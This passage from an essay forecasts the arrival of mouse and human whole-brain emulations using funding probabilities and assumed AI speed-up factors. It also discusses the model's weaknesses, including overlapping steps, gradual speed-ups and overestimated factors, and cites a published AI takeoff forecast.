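The funding probabilities have the least evidence behind them, and the forecast depends heavily on them. If a 2029 start has only a 10% chance and the chance that nobody pays in time rises to 50%, the chance of an emulation before 2050 falls from 56% to 33%.

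The calculation also treats funding and the speed-ups as independent, although an AI boom would probably bring both forward. A 2029 start would then coincide more often with speed-ups from 2031, which would raise the chance of an emulation in the 2030s. The six dates are artificially exact. A computer could instead draw each duration and factor from a range thousands of times, as Sandberg did. The resulting distribution would be smoother but no more reliable than the ranges.

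### The same calculation for a human

Suppose the project moves on to a generic human emulation as soon as the mouse emulation works. At today's pace, checking the functional rules and adapting them to humans might take five years, scaling up the scanning 20, and validation another five. The 20 years is Schons's estimate at the pace of Moore's law, and the other two numbers are guesses.

Without AI, the human emulation arrives in 2077. With speed-ups from 2031 and the same factors as before, the human stage takes

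5/5 + 20/2 + 5/2.5 = 1 + 10 + 2 = 13 years

and ends in late 2049. If the speed-ups begin in 2041, it ends in mid-2056.

Scanning takes ten of the 13 years, a far larger share than for a mouse. Doubling its speed-up factor to 4 saves five years, while doubling the factor for functional rules saves six months. In the memo with the one-year timetable, the human scan takes two to four months, which would require a factor of 60 to 120 here. The two timetables therefore differ mostly over how quickly AI could produce tens of thousands of suitable microscopes.

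A human emulation by any given date is also less likely than a mouse emulation, because the mouse emulation has to work first and someone then has to fund the next stage.

### Where the model is wrong

In practice, the steps overlap. If scanning and the work on functional rules both began in 2027 and only validation had to wait for them, the emulation would arrive in 2042 without AI, or in early 2034 with speed-ups from 2031. The ranking of the factors would also change. The scan would finish before the functional rules, so faster scanning would not bring the date forward.

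Speed-ups also arrive gradually. If the factors climbed steadily from 1 at the start of 2031 to their full values five years later, the emulation would arrive in mid-2038 instead of late 2036. A modest 25% speed-up from 2027 to 2031 would bring the date forward by only about two months.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) address this problem in a model of how fast AI itself might improve after the superhuman coder of the *AI 2027* scenario arrives. They estimate how long people alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next, then divide by a speed-up that grows along the way. Going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take people a median of about four years, unless the first coder were already good enough. Because the speed-up rises from 5-fold to 25-fold over that period, the simulated median is about four months. They published a revised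 model in December 2025.

Their work also shows how easy it is to overestimate speed-up factors. They assume that a superhuman coder writes code about 100 times faster, but estimate that research as a whole goes only five times faster because experiments still take time to run. For the superhuman researcher, they first multiplied guesses about its separate advantages and got a factor of 417. They thought this was too high and settled on 25, based mainly on surveys of AI researchers. Anyone who estimates a factor for neuroscience by multiplying gains from better analysis, fewer failures and better experiments could make the same mistake.

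Finally, like Sandberg's model, this one may be missing steps. If validation showed that the emulation needed to track a type of cell that the scan had ignored, the project might have to develop new labels and scan another brain. Three extra years of work would delay the emulation by 18 months if AI sped up that work by a factor of 2, but three years of waiting that AI couldn't shorten would delay it by the full three years.
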